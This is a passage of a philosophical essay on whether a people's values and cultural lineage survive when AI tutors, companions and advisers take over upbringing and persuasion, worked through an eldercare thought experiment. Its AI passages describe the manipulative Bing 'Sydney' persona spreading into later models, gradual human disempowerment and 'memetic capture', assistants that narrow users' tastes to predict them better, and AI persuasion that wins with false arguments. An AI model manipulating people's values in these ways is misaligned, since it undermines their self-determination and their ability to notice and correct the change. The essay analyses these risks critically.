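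These routes correspond closely to the two kinds of control in the social lineage account. Members of the culture lose positions of authority in the settings that form the young as machines take over making and selecting, and they stop being the other participants in those settings as machines take over conversation. A school with digital teachers and human classmates would still be partly under the people's control, but a child who learned alone from a digital tutor and spent the evening with a digital friend would have neither kind of link to the culture except through family.

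None of this requires a hostile machine or a plan. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems can readily supply unlimited patience and affection, which most people cannot get from other humans. Once much of a society's conversation runs through such systems, avoiding them puts people at a disadvantage. Societies have needed years to develop defences against spam, online propaganda and addictive social media, and faster cultural change would leave less time to develop new ones.

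In their paper's milder outcome, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. On the social lineage account, these cultures are very much alive, but a people can keep its lineage and still lose most of its influence over the wider culture its children will have to live in.

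An early and mostly harmless example of machine-borne culture is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies then slipped into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting, so the pattern, which humans had helped to spread, no longer depended on a human to perform it.

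### Do digital minds belong to the lineage?

Whether the lineage breaks when digital minds raise children depends on whether those minds are members of the culture. A digital tutor that learned nearly everything it knows from human writing has some claim to be one. Patten separates culture from ancestry and stresses that institutions can form people of any origin, including those not descended from the founders. He also allows that texts can help revive a culture with no living members. A tutor that learned from a people's books, letters and jokes might therefore count as a newcomer raised by that people, and its pupils as the next generation. Or human culture might branch, as French culture did after 1600, with one continuation human and the other digital.

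Much depends on whose writing a digital mind learned from. A mind trained on everyone's text was not raised in the particular culture of the people in the eldercare case, and Sahoo notes that a few languages, regions and social groups dominate the training data of AI systems. To a small people, such a tutor would be more like Misael's Spanish-speaking school than like a grandmother. After the initial training on text, developers also train their systems further to behave as the developers want. If the developer is a foreign company, outsiders have had authority over how the tutor was formed, whatever it has read. If digital minds learn more and more from one another's output, their link to human writing weakens with each generation.

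Even if a tutor avoided all these problems, people might still disagree about whether it belonged. Patten holds that how much shared formation a culture requires depends partly on why culture matters to the person asking. If it matters because it gives people good options and keeps valued practices available, a well-read digital tutor may serve as well as a human one. If it matters because people should shape their common life themselves, as Lovett and Zuehl argue about laws, descent from human texts is not enough, because humans would have supplied the material but would no longer be doing the raising. A judge would do best to record separately whether the culture of year thirty descends from the old one and whether the human people still directs it. A culture passed on by minds trained on human writing could easily descend from the old one without the human people still directing it.

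### Would anyone notice?

Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AI agents progressively displace the ways human communities produce, select, pass on and contest culture. Eventually, cultural change no longer mainly serves human flourishing or responds to human preferences, and humans can no longer recognise what has happened. He contrasts this with kinds of disempowerment that people notice, such as being unable to find work or having votes that no longer count. Because culture shapes what people want, a cultural shift feels to them like a change in their own wishes, and may never produce the sense of loss that would make them resist.

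If nobody could ever notice memetic capture, no evidence could count against a claim that it had happened, because silence would confirm the claim and protest would only show that the capture was not yet complete. This problem arises partly because Sahoo makes failure to recognise the displacement part of the definition. Captured people then fail to notice by definition, so the definition can't be used to estimate how often real displacement would escape attention. Sahoo's own example doesn't fit the definition either, since he presents Sydney as memetic capture on a very small scale, but journalists were writing about Sydney within weeks. Kulveit and colleagues report that AI companies now usually modify their public models to prevent the pattern.

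Sahoo does not consistently hold the extreme version. He proposes an index of human influence over culture and argues that accurate measurement, with enforcement, would reveal cultural misalignment within a fixed period, so he must think someone can detect it. A statistician could count how much time people spend talking to machines, or what share of their songs humans wrote, without holding any particular values, but people might no longer be inclined to mind the results.

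This more modest claim can be tested. If it is right, a people will object less as machines take over more of their culture, even if independent measures show their lives getting worse. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture shapes preferences, but they think researchers can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. It would count against Sahoo if objections grew fastest among the people with the most exposure, or if people born after the change regretted it.

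The evidence is thin and mixed. Phillips remarks that Misael's children are unlikely to mourn what they never knew, which supports Sahoo. But cultural revivals show that some descendants come to want back what their families gave up. Sahoo calls social media the nearest precedent, but it fits his claim badly, since the public has slowly become aware of online radicalisation and addictive feeds. The delay may be the real danger, because a people that notices after twenty years may find that no one still remembers how to do things differently.

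### Would people resist?

Noticing is only useful if people then act. In a critique from August 2026, Jedlička says he thinks the gradual scenarios underestimate how much people would act. He criticises the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that both describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would limit it, so society appears to slide towards disaster without serious opposition.

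In Jedlička's view, how people respond to a technology depends on how they interpret it, and their interpretations can lead to organised action. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and creative workers have more recently gone on strike over the use of AI. Countries with different institutions will also adopt AI at different speeds, so a single worldwide path is unlikely. When AI enters family life, schooling and elder care, some people will become attached to it. Others will feel that it threatens their freedom and push back, which psychologists call reactance. Jedlička expects these tendencies to produce branching futures and possibly open conflict between "AI-loyalists" and their opponents. The expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

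The critique makes an unopposed loss of culture look less likely, but it gives much weaker reasons to think the opponents would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. His precedents also come from times when employers and governments needed people's work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has given humans their leverage, and that AI could remove it. They also discuss why noticing the loss might not be enough, since companies that profit from replacing humans can use their wealth to influence politics and culture.

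His point about divergence between countries may matter most for culture. If one people has machines raise its children and its neighbour does not, each can see how the other's children turn out. The neighbour may notice a loss that people inside the culture no longer see. This check would weaken if every country used the same few AI tutors and companions.

### The four histories

History (a), in which open debate changed people's minds, resembles the Quiet Revolution. People who had grown up in the culture took part in the debate and raised the next generation. Digital minds influenced the outcome, as foreigners often have elsewhere. The culture has changed but is still the same culture, unless most of the editors, teachers and participants in the debate came to be digital minds that did not belong to the culture.

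The lineage also survives in history (d), where machines provided free care, because the machines looked after the old but did not raise the young. But children who no longer live with their grandparents hear less from the people who remember life before contact. This weakens the lineage a little in every history in which the duty disappears, including (a).

History (c), in which digital tutors raised the young, is the most likely case of a lost culture. As with the parents' complaint, the verdict depends partly on who chose the tutors. If the people's own school boards chose them, members of the culture kept their authority, and if the children also learned together, most of the participants were members too. The culture would then have continued without the duty. If a foreign company set the lessons and each child learned alone, little of the lineage would remain beyond what parents passed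 on in the evenings. Even then, the loss would not show that anyone wronged the culture's members, because a people can choose to give up control over upbringing, as Misael did for his own family.

Surprisingly, the companions in history (b) leave the culture's lineage intact, because they changed the feelings of adults who had already been raised, while families and schools carried on as before. The lineage would start to break if children also grew up with companions as their main conversation partners. Otherwise, the culture of year thirty is the old one without one of its duties, even though nobody ever gave its members a reason to drop it.

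## Judging a change by how it came about

Many people would object to the companions in history (b) even though the culture's lineage survived them. Their objection is to how the change came about, whatever they think of the result. A judge who could assess that process separately from the result would avoid part of the circularity problem, because she would not have to rank the old values against the new ones.

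### Ammann's argument

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that designers must make sure their AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in human values nor obstruct legitimate ones. Her premises are that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes people undergo.

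She uses "malleable" to mean that values could have developed differently. A child who hates violence may grow into a pacifist, or into someone who wants a strong state because it keeps the peace, and the early feeling doesn't determine which. Adults are in a similar position because nobody grows up with a view on every situation they will meet, and forming a view on something new changes what they value.

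A sceptic could reply that deep values stay fixed and only their applications change. Someone who wants a yellow box because she thinks it holds chocolates will lose interest when she learns it is empty, but she will still like chocolate as much as before. Ammann answers that one can always invent a deeper value to explain away a change. If a man comes to love poetry, the sceptic can call it a new means to the pleasure he always wanted, but that doesn't help predict whether he will come to love jazz.

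Ammann also uses jazz to illustrate the second premise. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it too. Both end up with the same value, so the difference must lie in the process. Ammann argues that the two processes differ in their degree of self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have freely chosen to attend her first meetings, but the cult then undermined her ability to leave.

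A third listener, Finley, had no view on jazz until a recommendation system showed Finley a stream of jazz videos. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out to learn anything either, and the company designed the system mainly to make money. Ammann considers this case only partly legitimate. She offers self-determination as a starting point for a theory of legitimacy and wants to test it against parenting and education.

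She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it usually describes an institution's procedures. A person can come to hold a bad value legitimately, just as a parliament can legitimately pass a foolish law. She prefers to ask about legitimacy because asking whether the new value is good runs into the circularity problem.

The third premise needs the least defence. Values change when people reflect, learn things and have new experiences, and AI systems already influence all of these. A system that predicts what someone wants can also improve its score by making that person easier to predict. For example, an assistant might gradually narrow a person's tastes to burgers and fries without anyone intending it.

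Records of what people prefer cannot show whether such a change was legitimate. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that a preference ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, so methods based on rankings tend to treat every change as equally valid. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that assistants should update their picture of a user's values quickly, so that they don't hold her to old ones. This would help Daniel, but the same assistant would accept the values Elsa took on in the cult just as quickly.

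### From a person to a people

The account cannot be extended to every collective change by asking whether most of a people's members changed their minds legitimately. In history (c), there may be no individual changes to assess. Individuals also have limited power to correct a collective change. A woman who still wanted to house her father might find that builders no longer made flats with a spare room.

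To judge whether a change was collectively self-determined, we therefore have to ask whether the people could notice it, discuss it and alter its course through their public debate and institutions. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has described an ideal process of this kind, which he calls democratic contractualism. As *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) explains it, everyone whom a moral problem might affect discusses it with the best available information, treating one another as equals and with sympathy. According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he intends the method for real people.

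Including everyone affected raises two difficulties. It would bring in digital minds, and Stilz's argument about the four suitors gives a people reason to resist that. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, also sees a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. For example, a father who despises his daughter-in-law has a stake in who houses him, but he would bring little sympathy to the discussion.

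### Five conditions

No society has ever held Kitcher's ideal conversation, so anyone judging a change in values needs conditions they can check against what actually happened. Five possible conditions are that people were given reasons and could respond to them, dissent remained possible, people could still see rival ways of life, the change was slow enough for them to reconsider, and no one who gained from the change controlled the channel through which it came.

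Giving reasons leaves people a chance to find a mistake before they act on it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that this matters even if an AI could foresee every effect of its decisions, because democratic government requires that people can challenge important decisions through recognised procedures. But a lot of good change does not come from argument. Daniel, for example, mostly listened to music. One commentator on Kitcher's work objects that moral progress has largely come from oppressed people eventually seizing some power. Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, thinks that neither conversation nor power explains enough, because habits and preferences also shift during long conflicts. When many American women took up paid work towards the end of the First World War, they undercut the claim that women were too fragile for public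 life. The condition should therefore count experience and protest as well as argument, as long as people can examine them and respond.

Nobody can correct an error without dissent, but people who are free to dissent may still not do so. Kitcher calls one form of this "false consciousness", in which members of a group accept that certain ideals are not for them. In the extreme case, nobody complains. Daughters-in-law who nursed the old for generations without protest may have been in this position. Kitcher proposes that societies periodically review such restrictions even when nobody has complained. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* replies that these reviews cannot be justified if progress consists only in following the procedure, because on that theory there is no problem where nobody perceives one. Someone who treats the process as evidence of progress, and not as the whole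 of it, can accept the reviews and give the absence of complaint little weight.

People can compare ways of living when the alternatives stay visible. Kitcher, following John Stuart Mill, favours communities in which individuals can try other ways of living and see how they turn out. AI advisers could make this harder. According to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, common training methods combine many people's preferences through what amounts to a hidden vote and do not preserve the spread of opinion. Still, some ways of life need many participants. For example, a village's shared care of its old people cannot survive if only one household takes part. And a people should not keep a cruel practice going so that its children can inspect it, since a good history book is enough to teach them about it.

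A slow pace gives people time to see the consequences of a change. Digital minds might put people in new situations faster than their moral thinking can adapt. But delay also harms people, and Kitcher believes that past moral progress was slower than it had to be. People may also fail to notice a slow change. The companions wore down the duty over thirty years, and hardly anyone thought about it.

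The condition about control of the channel has a precedent in the philosopher Bernard Williams's Critical Theory Principle. As Aytac (2022) states it in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, the power being justified should not itself produce people's acceptance of the justification. Aytac argues that the principle fits badly with Williams's aim of deriving political norms from political practice alone, but someone who does not share that aim can still use it to judge a change. Williams had coercive power in mind, so applying the principle to companies that sell companions extends it.

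A strict version of this test would also condemn the old duty to house parents, because parents controlled their children's upbringing, taught them this duty and stood to benefit from it. It is more reasonable to ask whether people could hear the opposite view elsewhere. Even if they could not, it does not follow that the value is wrong. A woman may learn that she was coerced into a belief and still think, perhaps correctly, that she would have reached it freely.

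### Fair conversations and unfair processes

One can check single conversations for some of these things. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out criteria for judging whether an AI assistant has distorted a user's values. Correcting a factual mistake or helping the user articulate values she already held does not count as distortion. A change of position is also acceptable if she has thought about the assistant's view, integrated it and feels that it represents her.

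Suppose every conversation in the country passed. Belief in the duty would still fall from 80% to 20% in thirty years if about one in 22 remaining believers gave it up each year and nobody changed back. Each of them could have done so after a patient and honest talk with a digital adviser. But if all the advisers lean slightly the same way, their small influences add up, whereas human advisers' differing biases might have cancelled out. Nobody else hears the objections people raise in private, either. The people would have abandoned the duty without ever discussing it together, and nobody could find the problem by examining any single conversation.

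The reverse can happen too, when flawed exchanges add up to good deliberation. Owen and Smith's *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn* reviews theories that judge a political system as a whole as well as by its parts. On one such theory, party caucuses, parliamentary debates, election campaigns and the bargaining afterwards all fall short of good deliberation, but together they can produce it if they happen in the right sequence. A newspaper that prints only one side of the eldercare debate may do no harm if its rival prints the other. Owen and Smith are sceptical of this approach as an ideal of deliberative democracy. Some caution is sensible, because people could excuse almost any unfair exchange by saying that it serves a larger system. A judge therefore has to look at both the individual exchanges and the whole system.

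### Upbringing, surrender and bad results

Nobody chooses their upbringing, so if legitimacy required people to choose the influences that form them, no culture would be legitimate, including the one that existed before contact. If we instead treat self-determination as a matter of degree, we can ask whether an upbringing leaves children able to question it later, and compare upbringing among digital minds with what human families and schools achieve. We should apply the same test to the old values, since most of the 80% who believed in the duty presumably learned it as children.

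A people might also use a good process to give up its control. After years of open debate, it could vote to put digital minds permanently in charge of its children's moral education. The vote would be legitimate, but later changes might not be, for the same reason that Elsa's free choice to attend a first meeting does not excuse what the cult did next. However, one of Ammann's readers compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop, and Ammann agreed that people can benefit from committing themselves for a time. A commitment with an end date is easier to defend than a permanent one, especially to children born after the vote. A people may also let its way of life go, as Misael did for his family. Judging only the process gives no grounds for objecting to that, so anyone who minds the loss needs a different argument.

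A society could hear everyone, deliberate for decades and still decide to neglect its old people. Whether this refutes judging a change by how it came about depends on what one expects from a process. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* adapts a distinction from John Rawls. A perfect procedure always produces progress and an imperfect one makes it more likely, but both presuppose a separate standard of progress. In a pure procedure, whatever results is progress because the procedure produced it. On the paper's reading, Kitcher's theory is purely procedural, since it counts a change as progressive if it would survive an endless series of properly conducted inquiries. Neglect that passed this test would have to count as progress, which is hard to accept. A defender can say that well-informed people who sympathised with the old would never choose it, but then the answer depends largely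 on the sympathy required at the start. The paper concludes that the prospects of pure proceduralism remain open.

Ammann avoids this problem because she does not equate legitimate with good. She accepts that her account would forbid even pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process allowed each person to back out. The test can therefore identify corruption in the sense of a change that someone imposes on a people, but it gives only indirect evidence of corruption in the sense of worse values.

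### Arguments that nobody can answer

A digital mind might argue so much better than any human that nobody could tell whether its case was flawed. Most people accept changing someone's mind through a quiet talk but condemn doing it as a cult might, by keeping her awake for days while repeating a slogan. This may be partly because a quiet talk is weak and leaves her able to refuse. A far abler mind might get the cult's results by talking quietly, even without being hostile. If someone asked it in good faith for the best case against housing one's parents, it might search thousands of arguments and find one that is wrong but that people cannot resist.

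Being persuaded is evidence for a claim only if true claims persuade more often than false ones. Suppose a digital mind is as likely to argue for a false moral claim as for a true one, and convinces 90% of listeners when the claim is true and 60% when it is false. A listener who thought the claim as likely true as false, and is now convinced, should be only 60% confident in it. If the mind could convince 90% of listeners in both cases, being convinced would give her no evidence for the claim. She would need some reason to think that the mind argues only for true claims, and this depends more on its honesty and judgement than on the argument.

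People have some protection against clever arguments because they hesitate when a conclusion feels wrong. But reasoning and feeling can go wrong together, particularly when the conclusion is convenient, such as one that frees people from caring for their parents. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the larger danger may come after developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, if people still lack the philosophical competence to keep persuasive systems from doing harm.

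A person does not wrong you merely by making an argument you cannot answer. Most patients cannot answer their doctors, but they can see who recovers and ask another doctor. Moral claims are harder to check, although people can verify the facts behind them and try living by them. A second digital mind could also argue the other side. This would help if the two were equally able and did not collude, but people might still be choosing between two arguments they could not follow. It is probably also easier to train a digital mind to persuade people than to defend them from manipulation, because training it to persuade only requires checking whether listeners changed their minds, while training it to defend requires distinguishing manipulation from useful information.

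If people cannot answer an argument, a judge should treat their agreement as deference to an expert, however many reasons the expert gave. Deference can be sensible, since refusing to listen to abler minds at all would mean losing their true arguments along with the false ones. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* discusses the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who holds that people unavoidably depend on others for most of what they know, but that too much deference puts them at moral and practical risk. He would reduce the risk through well-designed institutions. Even when deference is sensible, it counts for little as people's own reasoning, so the legitimacy of the change has to depend more on the other conditions. One useful sign would be whether people who had accepted the new view could defend it to one another years later without a digital mind's help.

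### The conditions applied to eldercare

History (a) does well. Digital minds gave reasons in public and people answered them, over years in which families who still housed their parents remained visible. A judge would want to know who owned the digital minds, since a company that also ran retirement homes would have gained from the change. She would also have to ask how good people's answers were, because if the digital minds could have won the debate from either side, people did little more than defer to them in public.

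History (b) does badly. The people received no reasons, so they had nothing to argue against. Dissent was legal, but nothing prompted it. The companies controlled the companions and profited from the engagement that made ageing parents seem tiresome, even if they gained nothing from the end of the duty itself. The people were in Finley's position, but their case is worse because Finley at least knew that the videos were about jazz, whereas nobody who bought a companion knew that it had anything to do with parents.

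History (c) is harder to judge, because every school leaves things out. The young could still have learned of the duty from grandparents who believed in it, if the two generations spent enough time together. As with the parents' complaint, much depends on who could change the lessons, but that power helps only if someone notices the omission in time. If parents noticed and chose to do nothing, the people gave up the duty in a largely legitimate way. If nobody noticed until the young had grown up, the change was much less legitimate, even though the tutors never told the children anything false.

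## Judging a change by what people would say before and after it

A society can change its values through a fair process and still end up neglecting its parents, so someone judging the change will usually want to know whether the new values are better than the old, as well as how they came about. Her own opinion is as partial as anyone's, so she could instead consult the people as they were before contact with digital minds, or as they are thirty years later. She could also ask whether the later people can point to a mistake that the earlier ones would recognise, or what the people would say if they were wiser and better informed than they have ever been.

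### Asking the earlier people

Suppose that before contact someone had described year thirty to the people and asked them to vote on it. People normally expect a say in what happens to them, and these are the only voters whose views digital minds have not yet influenced. In history (b), such a vote would have been useful, because many buyers would have decided against a companion if someone had warned them that it would slowly make them tired of their fathers.

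Letting people veto a change before it happens would block most moral reform. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay about what goal to give a superintelligent AI, imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had settled whether black people were people, instead of leaving it to the whites of each state. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but Yudkowsky thinks most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and might even wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. He expects any good future to contain something that horrifies people today, so he doubts that people in the past should have a veto.

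His example mostly leaves out enslaved people, who made up roughly one in six Americans in 1800. Few of them would have voted to stay in slavery. If we consult only those who held power, the past looks more hostile to reform than it was. In the eldercare case, anyone judging the change should therefore ask the daughters-in-law as well as the fathers. This helps only a little, because four in five people believed in the duty before contact, presumably including many daughters-in-law.

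It is also unclear how much to explain to the voters. Yudkowsky classifies what a person would want on further thought by its "distance" from her present self. At a short distance, she would readily agree once somebody explained it to her. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. If the earlier people would have approved of year thirty after a short explanation, that would be good evidence the change was their own development. But a ballot question can't contain thirty years of debate, and voters who had gone through the whole debate would no longer be the people they were before contact.

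People could more sensibly vote on how their values may change than on which values they end up with. They could agree in advance to accept whatever they came to believe after open argument. Someone judging the change would then have to examine how it came about, and would learn little from the vote about whether the result was good.

### Asking the later people

The opinion of people in year thirty deserves some weight because they have lived with the result, which earlier people could only imagine. Most adults are glad that someone made them learn to read, though few asked for it at five.

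But successful indoctrination also produces approval easily, so people's approval after a change doesn't count for much. Elsa, who joined the jazz cult in Ammann's example, loves jazz as sincerely as Daniel does. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) remarks that anyone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

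Regret would be more informative than approval. If many people in year thirty wish the change had never happened, even though it altered the standards they judge it by, something has probably gone wrong.

If a judge asks people only about the result, their answers won't help her tell the four histories apart. The earlier people would give much the same answer in all four, and so would the later people.

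Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, finds the same difficulty in designing an AI adviser for one person. The adviser can "drop anchor", holding the user to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon", following whatever values she now has. A lapsed vegetarian who says she no longer believes in vegetarianism may have changed her mind or may be making excuses. Lang wants the adviser to reason with her, and to expect more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. He discusses only individuals, but if millions of households had such advisers, the designers' choice between these policies would affect the values of a whole people.

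### Showing the earlier people a mistake

In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor proposes a way to compare two outlooks without simply trusting either. He thinks people despair of moral argument because they expect it to work like a proof that would convince anyone, whatever they already believed. Real moral arguments start from something the other person accepts or could not honestly deny. He points out that even the Nazis did not openly reject the ban on killing people. They claimed that their victims were not really of the same species or were a mortal danger, and such claims can be challenged with reasons.

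Such an argument is meant to show that moving from one view to another is a gain. It leaves open whether the new view is finally true, since a third view may later improve on both. Taylor describes three ways to show such a gain.

Sometimes the new view explains why the old one kept running into problems. Before Galileo, many natural philosophers held that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to say what pushes a cannonball once it has left the cannon. They knew this was a problem and looked in vain for hidden movers. Under theories of inertia, steady motion needed no explanation, which solved the problem and showed why the earlier searches had failed. Nobody could give an equally good account of a change from Galileo's view back to Aristotle's.

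At other times, the new view gives a larger role to something people had always recognised. In the mid-eighteenth century, the French authorities publicly tortured a man to death for parricide. Taylor thinks people of the time already saw pain as a reason against such a punishment, but they also believed that human society mirrored a cosmic order and that a gruesome punishment helped undo the evil of a gruesome crime. Once they lost that belief, they had much less to weigh against the pain.

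Finally, people may change their view by clearing up a confusion. Taylor imagines a boy, Pete, who screams at his parents and lords it over his younger siblings because he half-consciously believes that the eldest is owed more. Pete would never have defended this principle, and he gives it up when he recognises that he has been acting on it. He can be confident that he has improved because he knows how he got from the old view to the new one.

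Taylor takes the argument about Galileo from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre's *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* (1977) starts from everyday shocks, such as when a man who believes his employers value him highly is suddenly fired. MacIntyre thinks such a person needs a new story about his life that explains both how he could reasonably have held his beliefs and how they could have misled him so badly.

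Whole traditions can have crises of this kind. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* explains MacIntyre's view that a tradition progresses when its members solve its problems by its own standards of reasoning, and falls into crisis when they cannot. They may then find that a rival tradition can both solve the problem and explain why they were unable to. If so, their own standards give them reason to accept that the rival is superior.

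Critics have objected that this theory relies on the standards of MacIntyre's tradition and so doesn't escape relativism. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (Seipel, 2015) argues that the objection is mistaken. A more practical worry for a people living among digital minds is that someone could stage the crisis. An adviser who wanted to replace a value could first persuade people that it had failed them. Anyone judging the change would therefore want to know whether people felt the difficulty before the digital minds pointed it out, or could confirm it for themselves afterwards.

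### The abolition of slavery

Abolition passes this test about as well as any change could. Slaveholding societies already regarded killing, robbing and breaking up families as wrong. They made an exception for enslaved people, and defended it by claiming that enslaved people were naturally inferior, that scripture allowed slavery, or that the economy would collapse without it. Taylor notes that opponents of women's equality ended up in a similar position. Once they could imagine equality, they had to explain why it would unfortunately not work, and their explanations became steadily harder to defend.

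Many of slavery's defenders contradicted themselves. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, pointed out in an 1852 speech that Southern states punished enslaved people for crimes and forbade anyone to teach them to read. Both kinds of law presuppose that enslaved people can reason and answer for what they do. A slaveholder could see the inconsistency in his own state's laws without sharing Douglass's values.

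The reverse change, from rejecting slavery to accepting it, is far harder to defend. Abolitionists could explain why slaveholders believed what they did, since the belief was profitable and the law prevented most enslaved people from displaying abilities that would have refuted it. A believer in natural inferiority could not similarly explain Douglass, who was by then one of the best-known speakers in the country. Correcting a mistake could not lead a free society back to slavery, because abolitionists had not overlooked any fact about enslaved people that would support it.

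American slavery ended through war as well as argument, and many slaveholders never changed their minds. This doesn't affect the verdict on abolition, because the question is whether they could have recognised their mistake. But enough re-education could lead people to see almost any belief as a mistake. A judge therefore has to name the belief that the earlier people would have had to give up, and show that they had reasons of their own to do so.

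### Did history (a) correct a mistake?

Before open debate changed people's minds in history (a), they said that children must house their parents. Suppose that much of the work fell to daughters-in-law, as it did in South Korea. A son could then get credit for a duty that his wife carried out for parents who were not hers. People presumably also believed then that nobody should take credit for another person's work, so they could plausibly have seen that something was wrong.

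The argument shows that the new arrangement is better than the old one, at least for daughters-in-law. It does not show that the people should have dropped the duty, because they could have corrected the same mistake by telling the sons to do their share. That reformed version of the duty might have been better than either arrangement.

The participants in history (a) argued that parents were owed something other than a room. If the earlier people valued the duty to live with parents because it kept them safe and honoured, they might have accepted that an old woman in the back bedroom of a resentful household is neither safe nor honoured, and that she'd do better in her own home with frequent visits. If they thought that living together was itself the way to honour a parent, they would have thought this argument missed the point.

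The judge should then try the argument in reverse, asking whether someone in year thirty could persuade people to take up the duty again by showing them something they had overlooked. This seems quite possible. A critic might say that people wanted to free the daughters and forgot about loneliness, or that visits became rarer every year. The test gives no verdict if the stories in both directions are about equally convincing, as they may well be on the evidence in the example. The eldercare debate differs in this respect from the debate over slavery.

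A conclusion that saves people so much trouble also deserves a close look. Lang warns against moving from finding a principle intolerably hard to live by to claiming that it demands too much. Some of those who changed their minds in history (a) had probably thought it through, while others were tired and wanted permission to stop.

Even a real gain can bring losses. Taylor admits that people who come to see their way of life as one among many may be unhappier, and may lose goods that depended on not seeing it that way. A father who had never imagined that his son might turn him away had a security that a care contract cannot give him.

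In history (b), the later people might find these arguments after the change. They could then defend the result, but unlike Pete, they couldn't say they had reached it by clearing up a confusion, because the companions had only made them impatient.

### People who understand both sets of values

To show that the earlier people made a mistake they could have recognised, someone has to know what they believed and why. Otherwise, she will refute a caricature of their view. People in year thirty might say that people used to keep their parents at home because they were poor and did what their neighbours expected. That explanation is false in the eldercare case, which stipulates that people sincerely believed they had a duty to do so, but it would sound reasonable to anyone who had never met someone with that belief.

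*More about MacIntyre* (2006) recounts his example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who can live among both the native Irish and the English plantation owners. She would call the same town Doire Colmcille with the Irish and Londonderry with the English, and each name reflects that community's view of whose town it is. Only someone like her can tell whether an argument that satisfies one side answers what the other side actually thinks.

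Contact may leave few people who have held both views. History (a) still has many in year thirty, because many adults once believed in the duty and then gave it up, and a fifth of the people still believe in it. They can object when someone misdescribes the old view. In history (c), hardly anyone has held both views, because the change came with a new generation. The change might be defensible, but soon nobody would be able to check whether it was.

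Books and letters help, though perhaps less than one would hope. Taylor says we barely understand the place human sacrifice had in Aztec life, and that the dim understanding we do have disturbs more than it enlightens. Cortés simply concluded that the Aztecs worshipped the devil. Filial duty might look nearly as strange to people two centuries from now.

A digital mind that had read everything the earlier people wrote might state their case better than any living person could. It would be a useful witness, but a poor substitute for human witnesses if digital minds had also helped cause the change, because people would be relying on an interested party to learn about the alternative.

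### Asking an idealised people

Yudkowsky's essay proposes that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. These wishes count only to the extent that they converge. Yudkowsky meant the proposal as a starting point that the AI might replace with something better, and he said he might scrap the idea within a year. The idea can also be used to judge changes in values, by counting a change as growth if the idealised people would approve of it.

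The idea starts from ordinary cases. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. In another case, Fred decides to murder Steve. He says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that nobody should kill out of hatred. If he were more the person he wishes to be, the plan would horrify him.

Ignorance distorts the judgement of people before contact, and the companions may have distorted the judgement of people afterwards. An idealised people would have neither problem, and they could also condemn practices that nobody yet objects to. Yudkowsky worries that we may look like barbarians to people only a little further on. In the eldercare case, one could imagine idealising both the people before contact and the people of year thirty. If both groups arrived at the same opinion of the duty, their agreement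 would be strong evidence for that opinion.

Carlsmith objects that idealising a person might not lead to a single set of values, because it involves many steps and their order may matter. The order in which she reads books or meets friends can change the values she ends up with, even if she eventually reads and meets them all. For example, a woman who nursed her father for years before hearing the case against a duty to care for one's parents might never accept it, but if she had heard it first, she might never have nursed him.

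It is also unclear which experiences should count as learning. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist knows it would convert him too. He will think it is a kind of brainwashing unless he reads it, in which case he will think it opened his eyes. Telling him to idealise himself doesn't settle whether he should read it. He could choose the idealisation procedure he now favours, but he may be undecided or mistaken about that. He could choose the one his idealised self would favour, but then he has to know which idealised self to consult. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

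An idealised version of a person may also have little in common with the original. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a mathematical game, started at random, will eventually die out. The scientist knows much more, but it is hard to believe that the hunter-gatherer really wanted to know the answer to her question.

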